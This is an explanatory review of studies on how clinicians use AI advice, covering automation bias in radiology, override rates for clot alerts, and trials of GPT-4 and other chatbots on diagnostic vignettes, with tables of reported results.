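AI can also affect what a clinician recommends without changing the diagnosis. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Each resident saw some reasonable estimates and some that were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. The residents chose a BI-RADS category and then a plan, such as a biopsy or a routine scan in a year.

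| | Right category: correct / wrong estimate | Right plan: correct / wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| First three years of training | 57% / 39% | 77% / 45% |
| Last two years of training | 88% / 85% | 91% / 89% |

Wrong estimates made the junior residents less accurate on both measures, with a larger drop for their plans. Across both groups, residents who had chosen the right category despite a wrong estimate still followed the estimate in their plan 19% of the time. A reader study that recorded only the category would have counted these cases as successes.

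The 19% is probably too high as an estimate of the AI's effect, because the residents also chose the wrong plan in 16% of the cases where the AI's estimate was correct. They were also working from text, and the reference standard was the opinion of two radiologists. Still, the results suggest that doubting a bad estimate doesn't always stop residents from following it. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 when its estimate was right and 2 when it was wrong.

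### Overrides in everyday practice

These experiments cover a few dozen readers and last a few hours or weeks. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses a much larger record from everyday practice, covering 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) at a large American health system. In all, 389 radiologists signed the reports. The health system introduced the AI at eight sites between 2019 and 2022, and slightly more than half of the scans date from after its introduction. When the software finds a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

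In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the clots the AI reported. This rate fell to about 12% by the second year and then levelled off. When the AI found nothing, radiologists diagnosed a clot in 2% to 3% of cases, and this hardly changed over time.

Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others rejected almost none. Some of this variation is noise, because the quarter of radiologists who read the fewest scans had read a median of seven each, and the AI flagged only about one scan in ten. Years of experience had no clear relationship with how often a radiologist agreed with the AI. This is consistent with the experiments, where experience mainly helped readers resist wrong advice, because an override rate counts right and wrong advice together.

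Death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year were roughly the same before and after the AI arrived, but this is weak evidence that the change in overrides neither harmed nor helped patients. The fall in overrides from 30% to 12% affected 18 of every 100 flags, and the AI flagged 11% of scans, so only about 2 reports in 100 would have come out differently. That is too few for a real effect to show clearly in the overall death rate. The mix of patients also changed, with emergency departments supplying 56% of the scans before the AI and 75% afterwards. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to use the staggered introduction of the software to estimate its effect on patients, but have so far reported only descriptive comparisons.

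### Learning or complacency

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer three explanations for the fall in overrides. Radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right. They may have become complacent and checked less carefully. Or they may have worried about legal liability if they rejected a flag and the patient turned out to have a clot.

A falling override rate doesn't show whether radiologists are learning when to trust the AI or becoming complacent. Suppose that 90 of every 100 flags are correct and 10 are wrong. These invented figures show two ways the override rate could fall from 30% to 12%.

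| | Correct flags rejected (of 90) | Wrong flags rejected (of 10) | Override rate | Flagged scans reported correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 22 | 8 | 30% | 76 |
| Second year, learning | 4 | 8 | 12% | 94 |
| Second year, complacency | 10 | 2 | 12% | 82 |

Radiologists who have learned still reject most of the false alarms, while complacent ones accept them. But even complacent radiologists report more of the flagged scans correctly than they did in the first year, because most flags are right. Complacency would do more harm on scans with no flag, if radiologists stopped looking for the clots that the AI misses.

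A hospital would need an independent reference standard to fill in this table with real numbers. Experts could reread a random sample of flagged and unflagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's output or the original report. The study compares radiologists only with the AI, so it has no such standard. The share of unflagged scans on which radiologists found a clot stayed at 2% to 3%, which is mild evidence against complacency, but nobody knows how many clots both the radiologist and the AI missed.

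Some patients whose radiologist had rejected an AI flag had another scan within 30 days. On the second scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. The published percentages imply that this group had only 26 patients. A clot could also have formed between the two scans, and patients who have a second scan are not typical of everyone whose flag a radiologist rejected.

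Records of how radiologists use the software could also help. This system logged whether they moved the cursor over the picture in the alert. Those who did so for about a quarter of alerts accepted 91% of the AI's positive findings. Those who did so rarely and those who did so most often both accepted about 81%, perhaps because the first group ignored the alerts and the second examined them sceptically. A log of how long radiologists spent on the images themselves would be more useful, because complacent radiologists should spend less time searching.

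The hospital would also have to follow the same radiologists over time. Radiologists stayed in the data for an average of 1.7 years, so many of those reading scans in later years may not have been there at the start. The developer improved the software's interface during the study, and the average radiologist's monthly count of these scans nearly doubled, which could have encouraged deference to the AI. The hospital could address several of these problems by hiding the AI's output for a random sample of scans until the radiologist had written a first opinion. This would show what radiologists conclude on their own, how often they change their opinion after seeing the AI's output, and whether their unaided skill is declining.

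### Testing the remedies

RSNA's *AI bias may impair accuracy* lists several ways to reduce automation bias that Dratsch suggested after the mammography experiment, including showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Making radiologists feel accountable could backfire if it leads them to feel, like the two in the aneurysm study, that ignoring the AI is legally risky.

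Explanations have had mixed results. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38 of them, these features made the AI easier to interpret or readers more accurate, but 22 found that some kinds of explanation added to mental effort or led people to rely on the AI too much, and some studies found both. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a gain for physicians who are not radiologists, but the gain came from correct advice, and an explanation works as a safeguard mainly by helping physicians spot incorrect advice.

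Rainey and colleagues tested heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. On examinations that showed an abnormality, participants' accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72% once they also saw the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. The AI in this study was poor, and a better one might produce more helpful heatmaps, but heatmaps meant to protect against wrong advice have to work when the AI is wrong.

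A confidence display has the same weakness. It can warn readers about doubtful output only if the AI is usually less confident when it is wrong. In one case from a study of such a display, the AI was 99.3% confident that an abnormal examination was normal. Participants' accuracy rose from 49% before any feedback to 63% after they saw the AI's diagnosis and confidence when the AI was right, but fell from 62% to 58% when it was wrong. The study had no group that saw the diagnosis without the percentage, so it can't show whether the percentage itself helped or hurt.

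Another approach, selective prediction, is to withhold AI output that is likely to be wrong. Developers have mostly tested it in simulations, which assume that clinicians will then decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians, who worked through written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The AI made a separate prediction for each condition, and when it withheld one, the screen showed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The results below are for the conditions on which the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

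| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments omitted | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still omitted treatments that patients needed. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that conditions with a displayed prediction came to mind more easily. Omitting a treatment can be the worse error in these patients, so a hospital might reasonably prefer no AI to this version.

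The experiment also tested selective prediction under favorable conditions. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the system hid every wrong prediction and very few correct ones. A real system has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, and it will show some of the wrong ones. On the other hand, among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support software before, omitted treatments rose by only 2 points when the AI withheld its prediction, compared with 13 points among the rest. Those 78 were more often physicians and tended to be older, so experience with AI may not explain the difference, but the difference is large enough to justify testing whether practice with the system helps.

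## Why accurate AI advice may not make radiologists more accurate

Clinicians gain less from an AI than its accuracy would suggest, partly because they follow its advice when it is wrong. Radiologists can also combine the AI's output poorly with what they already know, even when the AI is more accurate than they are. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on this. The paper, by three economists and a medical AI researcher, was first released in 2023 and revised in August 2026.

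### The experiment

The experiment had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. They worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with AI advice added, with the patient's clinical history added, or with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was an image classifier trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding.

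The radiologists also gave a probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Five chest specialists at another hospital set the reference standard using each patient's X-ray and history. A finding counted as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main results cover two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that could be pneumonia) and abnormalities of the heart and the structures around it.

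No single design could answer every question, so Agarwal and colleagues used three.

| | Radiologists | Patients each | Order of readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design 1 | 159 | 60 | 15 different patients in each condition |
| Design 2 | 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, at least two weeks apart |
| Design 3 | 35 | 50 | Every patient without AI first, then with it |

Unlike design 1, designs 2 and 3 can show how the AI changed a radiologist's view of a particular patient. However, memory could affect the results in design 2, and a second look could affect them in design 3.

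### The average effect

The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and the radiologists' unaided estimates would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect of advice by calculating how far each estimate was from the reference standard. A radiologist who says 70% when the finding is present has an error of 30 points. The table shows how AI advice and clinical history changed the average error and the average distance from the AI's prediction, with 95% confidence intervals.

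| | With neither | Change with AI | Change with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the AI's prediction | 21.2 points | −4.0 (−4.6 to −3.4) | −0.1 (−0.5 to 0.3) |
| Error | 22.6 points | +0.3 (−0.5 to 1.1) | −0.9 (−1.7 to −0.1) |

The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions but became no more accurate on average. The confidence interval is narrow enough to rule out an improvement of much more than half a point. Clinical history reduced the error by 4%, a small but statistically significant amount. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

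### When the advice helped and when it hurt

The average combines gains on some cases with losses on others. When the AI's predicted probability of a finding was below 20%, its advice made the radiologists more accurate. When the prediction was in the middle of the range, they did worse than with no advice and made more wrong decisions about treatment. Too few predictions were above 80% to give a clear result.

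The advice also seemed to help radiologists who had been unsure and to hurt those who had been confident that a finding was absent. This is weaker evidence, because some of this pattern could appear without AI. A radiologist who is confident and right the first time can hardly improve on a second reading but can get much worse.

The losses on uncertain predictions are surprising because a perfectly rational radiologist would give such predictions little weight and would never do worse on average with more information. The radiologists must therefore have made some systematic error in combining the AI's evidence with their own.

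### Two errors in combining evidence

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 50%, which is odds of 1 to 1. The AI then makes a prediction that it makes four times as often for patients with the disease as for patients without it. That ratio of four is called the likelihood ratio. If the AI's evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio:

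1 × 4 = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%

But the AI looked at the same image and reacted to the same shadow, which the radiologist has already taken into account. Among patients whose X-rays look this suspicious to the radiologist, suppose that the AI makes this prediction only 1.5 times as often for those with the disease. The right calculation is then

1 × 1.5 = 1.5, or odds of 1.5 to 1, which is 60%

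A radiologist who moves to 80% has counted part of the evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues call this signal dependence neglect. They also test for a second error, automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence less weight than one's own. Their model of how radiologists reach an estimate is

reported odds = (AI's likelihood ratio)ᵇ × (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ

A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and use the likelihood ratio that allows for the overlap. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88 and used the ratio that ignores the overlap, so they seem to have made both errors.

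With these values, the radiologist in the example would estimate 59% rather than 80%, because four to the power 0.26 is about 1.4. That estimate is almost exactly right because the two errors happen to cancel out here, but they don't always. The table shows three situations in which the radiologist starts at 50% and sees the same prediction from the AI.

| What the AI's prediction adds | Right answer | Estimate with both errors |
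|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1: the AI noticed something the radiologist missed | 80% | 59% |
| 1.5 to 1: the AI reacted to the same shadow | 60% | 59% |
| 1 to 1.5: the AI saw the same shadow and found it less suspicious | 40% | 59% |

In the last row, the radiologist moves in the wrong direction, which can easily happen when the AI's prediction is uncertain. The two main findings were present about 15% of the time, so an AI prediction of 41% by itself raises the odds of a finding roughly fourfold. But 41% may be a reason for doubt if the radiologist is already at 50% because of the same shadow. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them. This could cause more false alarms. Using the same data, Patel found in *Impact of AI Assistance on Radiologist Follow-up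 Recommendations in Chest Radiography* that radiologists with AI were more likely to recommend treatment or follow-up than those with only the history.

Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the losses. A radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap. In 25% of readings, the radiologist would move the right way without going too far, and in these AI advice reduced the error by 9.5 points. In 52%, the radiologist would move the right way but might overshoot, and the error rose by 3.2 points. In the other 23%, the radiologist would move the wrong way, and the error rose by 4.2 points. Together these give

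0.25 × (−9.5) + 0.52 × 3.2 + 0.23 × 4.2 = +0.3

which matches the average effect of close to zero. The sorting relied on the radiologists' unaided estimates, so a second reading without AI might have produced part of these changes too.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and their accuracy improved most clearly in those cases. This is evidence against a possible simpler explanation, that fear of liability leads radiologists to raise their estimates when the AI gives a high probability but never to lower them.

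The evidence for double counting is stronger than the evidence for underweighting. Some radiologists' percentages were systematically too high or too low. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected for this, the weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own. The version of the model in which radiologists ignore the overlap between the two still fitted better than the alternatives.

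Both errors are consistent with the experiments in which radiologists followed wrong advice, because a radiologist can give the AI too little weight overall and still follow it in cases where it adds no useful information.

### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. If a department could identify them in advance, it could give the AI only to them. In 2024, members of the same research group looked for ways to predict who would benefit among 140 of the radiologists. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists’ Performance?* reports their main finding, that the AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI before predicted who gained.

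Radiologists' accuracy without AI was also a poor predictor of how much they gained from using it. The researchers found a strong link between low skill and large gains when they measured both on the same cases. But this method can mislead, because a radiologist who happens to read a few cases badly without AI will look unskilled, and will then seem to improve a great deal when reading the same cases with it. When the researchers measured skill and gains on separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant.

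*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) repeated the search with all 227 radiologists and 15 findings. It added a measure of calibration, which here means how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their accuracy. Overall accuracy rose from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it.

| Comparison | Difference in gain from AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate radiologists, with equal calibration | +0.7 points | 0.005 |
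| Better-calibrated radiologists, with equal accuracy | +0.5 points | 0.026 |

Each row compares radiologists one standard deviation apart. The results make sense, because less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct, and well-calibrated ones have a better idea of when they need help. But neither link was significant in a group of 140 radiologists that was probably close to the 2024 sample, and the link with calibration was not significant under two other measures of calibration. The two studies are compatible, because the estimates for the smaller group are in the same direction but less precise. The differences are also too small and uncertain for a department to use them to decide which radiologists should have the AI. A department with enough cases could decide more reliably by testing its own radiologists with and without the AI.

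### Assigning each case to the AI or a radiologist

People also fail to make full use of AI on tasks other than reading chest X-rays. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations were more successful on tasks where people alone did better than the AI.

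This suggests choosing between the radiologist and the AI for each case. Some breast screening trials do something similar by using an AI's score to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best policy for airspace opacity, using the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist without AI, or a radiologist with it. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing. They estimated from the radiologists' decisions that a false positive is about half as bad as a missed finding.

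If missing a finding costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. As that cost rises, the policy sends more cases to radiologists, up to 51%. Most of these go to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction, since uncertain predictions tend to mislead radiologists. The most accurate policy reduces the harm from errors compared with having unaided radiologists read everything. It also saves $4.90 per case, because the AI handles 49% of cases. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading, the policy would show them the prediction in far more of their cases.

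A real department would probably save less than the calculation suggests, because it covers one finding at a time. A radiologist who no longer has to look for airspace opacity still has to open the X-ray to look for a broken rib. Radiologists might also read differently if they know the AI has passed a case to them, just as clinicians in the acute respiratory failure experiment behaved differently when the system withheld its prediction.

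In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) used the design 1 readings to train a model to choose among the same three options for each case. They tested it on 65 X-rays not used in training. When radiologists' time was treated as free, the model's choices gave an average error of about 21.9 points, compared with 24.3 points for the best single option, which was to have a radiologist with AI read every case. When radiologists' time was treated as expensive, the model sent every case to the AI, so it did no better than the AI alone.

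A simple rule would have achieved about half of that 2.5-point gain without a separate choice for each patient. It would use the AI alone for the heart findings, where the AI did as well as the new policy, and a radiologist with AI for airspace opacity. However, nobody could have been sure that this rule would work before seeing the results. With only 65 X-rays, the other half of the gain could easily be due to chance.

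*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that, without further assumptions, any rule for combining a human's and an AI's judgments can be less accurate than either alone, unless it in effect always follows the same one. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of the cases it is confident about and 60% of the rest, and the two groups are the same size. A radiologist is right on 100% of the first group and 50% of the second, because the cases that are hard for the AI are even harder for the radiologist. Using the AI's answers for its confident cases and the radiologist's for the rest gives 72.5% accuracy, compared with 75% for the radiologist alone and 77.5% for the AI alone. A hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its radiologists are on the cases the AI finds difficult, which it can't work out from the AI's confidence.

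### Objections to the experiment

CheXpert dates from 2019 and gave radiologists only a percentage, without marking what it had found. It outperformed 89% of radiologists at recognising a partly collapsed lung but only 43% at recognising air around the lung. A better AI would make fewer uncertain predictions, which are the ones that did harm. But it would still use the same image as the radiologist, and radiologists who gave it too little weight would waste more good advice.

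Studies of newer AI have so far been much smaller. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists test a report-drafting model on 50 X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment with ten readers and 100 chest cases. In one part, GPT-5 gave advice based on clinical data and radiologists' written descriptions of the images. Such advice can't draw on anything the radiologist left out of the description, so double counting could be an even greater risk. Agarwal and colleagues say their conclusions may not hold for generative AI.

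The reference standard matters more, because the five experts could be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with other standards, including the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment.

| Reference standard | Radiologists the AI outperformed | Change in error with AI | Change in error with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 78% | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Expert panel, clear cases only | 61% | +0.7 | −0.4 |
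| Other participants, with history | 43% | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other participants, X-ray only | 48% | +1.9 | +0.3 |

The claim that the AI was better than most radiologists depends on the standard. Other participants may share the ordinary radiologist's mistakes, which would make the AI look worse than it is, but the 78% is still much less certain than it first appears. The finding that AI advice didn't help is more robust. Even under the most favourable standard, which used the panel's average probability instead of a yes or no, the improvement was only 0.6 points.

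The benefit of clinical history is less certain. It was largest when the panel that set the standard had seen the history, and it disappeared when the panel had seen only the X-ray. This may be because the history helps radiologists reach the right diagnosis, which would make a standard set without it less accurate. But readers with the history may also have agreed with the panel more often just because they had the same information. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

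Finally, the radiologists had little time to get used to the AI. They saw 50 examples of its output before they started, and most then read 60 cases, half of them with AI. In design 2, which lasted at least six weeks, the AI's effect was about the same in every session. But this design had only 33 radiologists, all from one health system in Vietnam, and they got no feedback on which predictions were right. The falling override rates for blood clots in the lungs suggest that radiologists may adapt more over several years of practice.

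Trusting the AI more would not necessarily make radiologists more accurate. If they learn from experience that the AI is usually right, but not that it often reacts to the same shadow they do, they will correct one error and keep the other. The radiologist in the example would then move from 50% to 80% instead of to 59%, which is closer to the right answer of 60%.

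## Testing language models and search tools on written cases

CheXpert gave every radiologist the same percentage for the same X-ray. A language model's advice depends on what the user types, so two doctors with the same patient and the same model can get different answers. A useful test of a chatbot therefore has to include the doctor's conversation with it.

Researchers mostly test language models and search tools with vignette trials, which use written descriptions of patients, usually with the history, examination findings and test results. They randomly assign participants to work through the same vignettes with or without the tool. Graders then score the answers against a rubric without knowing which group wrote them. Each participant sees a case only once, so remembering the case or getting a second look at it can't affect the results. But a physician finishes only a few cases in an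 hour, so a small trial can easily miss a moderate benefit.

### Diagnosis with GPT-4

The best-known early example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). In late 2023, they gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All the physicians could use their usual resources, such as Google and the reference work UpToDate, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The vignettes came from real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each vignette, the physician listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then gave a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

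| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with usual resources | 74% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 as well | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. Sánchez points out that this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access to it, also after adjustment, but that estimate comes from only three runs through the cases and has a confidence interval from 2 to 30.

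All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot, but Goh and colleagues suggest that they may have used it badly. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the physicians had no training in prompting. Physicians may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test any of these explanations.

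The scoring may also have favoured the model. Only 4 of the rubric's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and the next steps. The other 15 are for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, which a physician with a time limit may list less fully than a chatbot. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave the newer GPT-5 only the opening of four of the same cases, about 40 words or fewer each, and it scored at least 80% of the maximum on all four. An AI grader trained on physicians' scores marked these answers, so the exact figures are uncertain. But 40 words are rarely enough to diagnose a difficult case, so the results suggest that the rubric gives a lot of credit for sensible guesses. GPT-4's score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that it would diagnose 92% of patients correctly.

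### Decisions about treatment

Much of the same team ran a second trial, this time on deciding what to do for a patient, which often has no single right answer. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 92 physicians up to five written cases, again with or without GPT-4. One question was how to follow up a lung nodule found by chance on a scan, which depends partly on whether the patient is likely to return for another scan.

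Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it scored 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The rubric gave points for every action the experts considered reasonable, which is more than anyone would think of, so scores this low don't mean poor care.

Some of the gain may have come from longer answers. Under the rubric, answers earned points for correct statements and lost none for wrong ones, so adding more statements could raise a score but not lower it. The physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues suggest that using the chatbot made them pause and think about the patient's circumstances, which would be a different benefit from getting better information.

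### Merging two opinions

The result of the diagnosis trial led some of its researchers to redesign how physicians and the model work together. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the new design with 70 clinicians in late 2024 and early 2025, using the same vignettes and rubric. They gave GPT-4 long instructions but did not retrain it. The clinician and the AI were each supposed to assess the case independently. The AI then compared the two assessments, showing where they agreed and the points for and against each diagnosis. The clinician could discuss the case with the AI before submitting a final answer.

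One group of clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other group wrote a full answer first, then pasted it into the system along with the case.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with usual resources | 75% |
| Clinician's opinion first, then AI | 82% |
| AI's opinion first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% to 90% |

The two ways of using AI did not differ significantly in the overall score. The clinicians whose first answers scored 75% were the same ones who then consulted the AI, so the rise to 82% could include the benefit of a second look. The 10-point advantage of the AI-first group is better evidence because it compares clinicians whom the researchers assigned to different groups at random. It may still be a little too large if clinicians who knew that help was coming put less effort into their first answers.

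Everett and colleagues credit the workflow rather than a better model, since GPT-4 alone had scored about as well in the 2024 trial. This is plausible, but several things had changed at once. A facilitator showed the clinicians how to paste in the whole case, so the AI always had all the facts. The AI also responded to the clinician's own reasoning, which an ordinary chatbot does only if asked. More of the clinicians used generative AI at least weekly (39%, compared with 16% in the earlier trial). No group used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison, so pasting in the whole case might have been enough by itself.

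The two opinions were also not independent. When clinicians went first, the AI didn't always disregard their answer, despite instructions to do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases where it had already seen them and 3% where it hadn't. A clinician who takes this agreement as confirmation is counting the same evidence twice, much as the radiologists did with CheXpert. Developers could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the clinician's answer.

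The AI sometimes made answers worse. Among clinicians who gave their opinion first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI.

### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that tested the effect of wrong advice. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half received the model's normal recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

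Physicians who received the normal recommendations scored 84.9%, and those who received the flawed ones scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over six cases, three of which had no errors. If the errors had no effect on those three, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger.

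The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of training. It doesn't show whether the training helps, because every participant had taken the course. It also can't show whether a model with this many errors is worse than no model, because no group worked without GPT-4o.

### Members of the public

Patients use chatbots too, and they may not know which facts a doctor would need. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) summarises a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors and said what the problem might be and what to do, such as seeing a family doctor or going to the emergency department. The ten scenarios ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026).

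The researchers assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use, which for most people was a search engine. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Identified the condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 95% | 56% |
| People using a model | 34% | 44% |

People with a chatbot chose the right action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at identifying the condition. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that people who used search tools identified the condition correctly more than 40% of the time, a statistically significant difference from those with a chatbot.

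Many participants gave the chatbot only part of the scenario, although they had all of it in front of them. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two participants told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario came from bleeding around the brain. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and got the correct advice, which was to get help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got advice to rest in a dark room for a possible migraine. A doctor would probably have asked the second participant how quickly the headache began.

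The models often mixed good and bad suggestions, and participants had trouble telling them apart. Some ignored the right diagnosis even when a model suggested it.

These results are weak evidence about doctors, who know which symptoms matter and can often recognise a bad suggestion. The participants were also imagining an illness. Someone who was actually ill would know more about their symptoms but might be too frightened or unwell to describe them clearly.

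### Dividing up the 61-point drop

Raman and colleagues used this experiment to estimate roughly how much a benchmark misses by leaving out the user. They changed one condition at a time.

| Condition | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes the query, with all the facts | 95% | |
| Patients write it, in a single message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients have a conversation with the model | 64% | 19 points |
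| People give their own final answer | 34% | 30 points |

The size of each drop depends on the order of the steps, because an answer that is already wrong can't be lost again. Suppose that each step preserves a fixed share of the correct answers that reach it. The shares would be 87% for patients' wording (83 divided by 95), 77% for conversation and 53% for people's final answers. The result is the same in any order:

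0.95 × 0.87 × 0.77 × 0.53 = 0.34

The number of points lost at each step depends on the order in which researchers measure the steps. If they had started with people's final answers, by showing people what the model says when a doctor writes the query, that step would have started from 95 points instead of 64.

| | Points lost, original order | Points lost, reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' wording | 12 | 4.9 |
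| Conversation | 19 | 11.6 |
| People's final answers | 30 | 44.5 |

The figures in the last column were calculated with fixed shares, but the shares probably vary. Conversation may do more harm when patients reveal the facts a few at a time than when a doctor types everything into the first message. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the split is approximate and use it only to decide which differences are most important to test. They note that wording and conversation together account for 31 points whichever of the two comes first, but this is true only if people's final answers stay last. In the reverse order, with final answers first, the two account for about 16.

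The last 30 points were calculated by subtracting the first two drops from the total, not measured directly. They include cases in which people ignored the right answer or picked the wrong one from a list, along with any error in the estimates for the earlier steps. If the true accuracy after conversation were 70% instead of 64%, the remainder would be 36 points, even though people had behaved the same way. To measure people's judgement directly, researchers could randomly show them correct, incorrect or mixed advice and record what they conclude.

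### Answers with citations

Some tools for clinicians search the medical literature and cite their sources, which should make errors easier to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) wanted to know what physicians decide after reading those sources. According to their paper, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, earlier studies of such tools had measured the accuracy of the answers or how highly clinicians rated them.

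The search tool CORA searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then writes an answer with links to the passages it used. In this study it ran on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a hospital can run on its own computers. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw CORA's choice and the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that choice, and could then change their own answer.

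The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 answers from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Their response to CORA depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported its answer.

| | Support found | No support found |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

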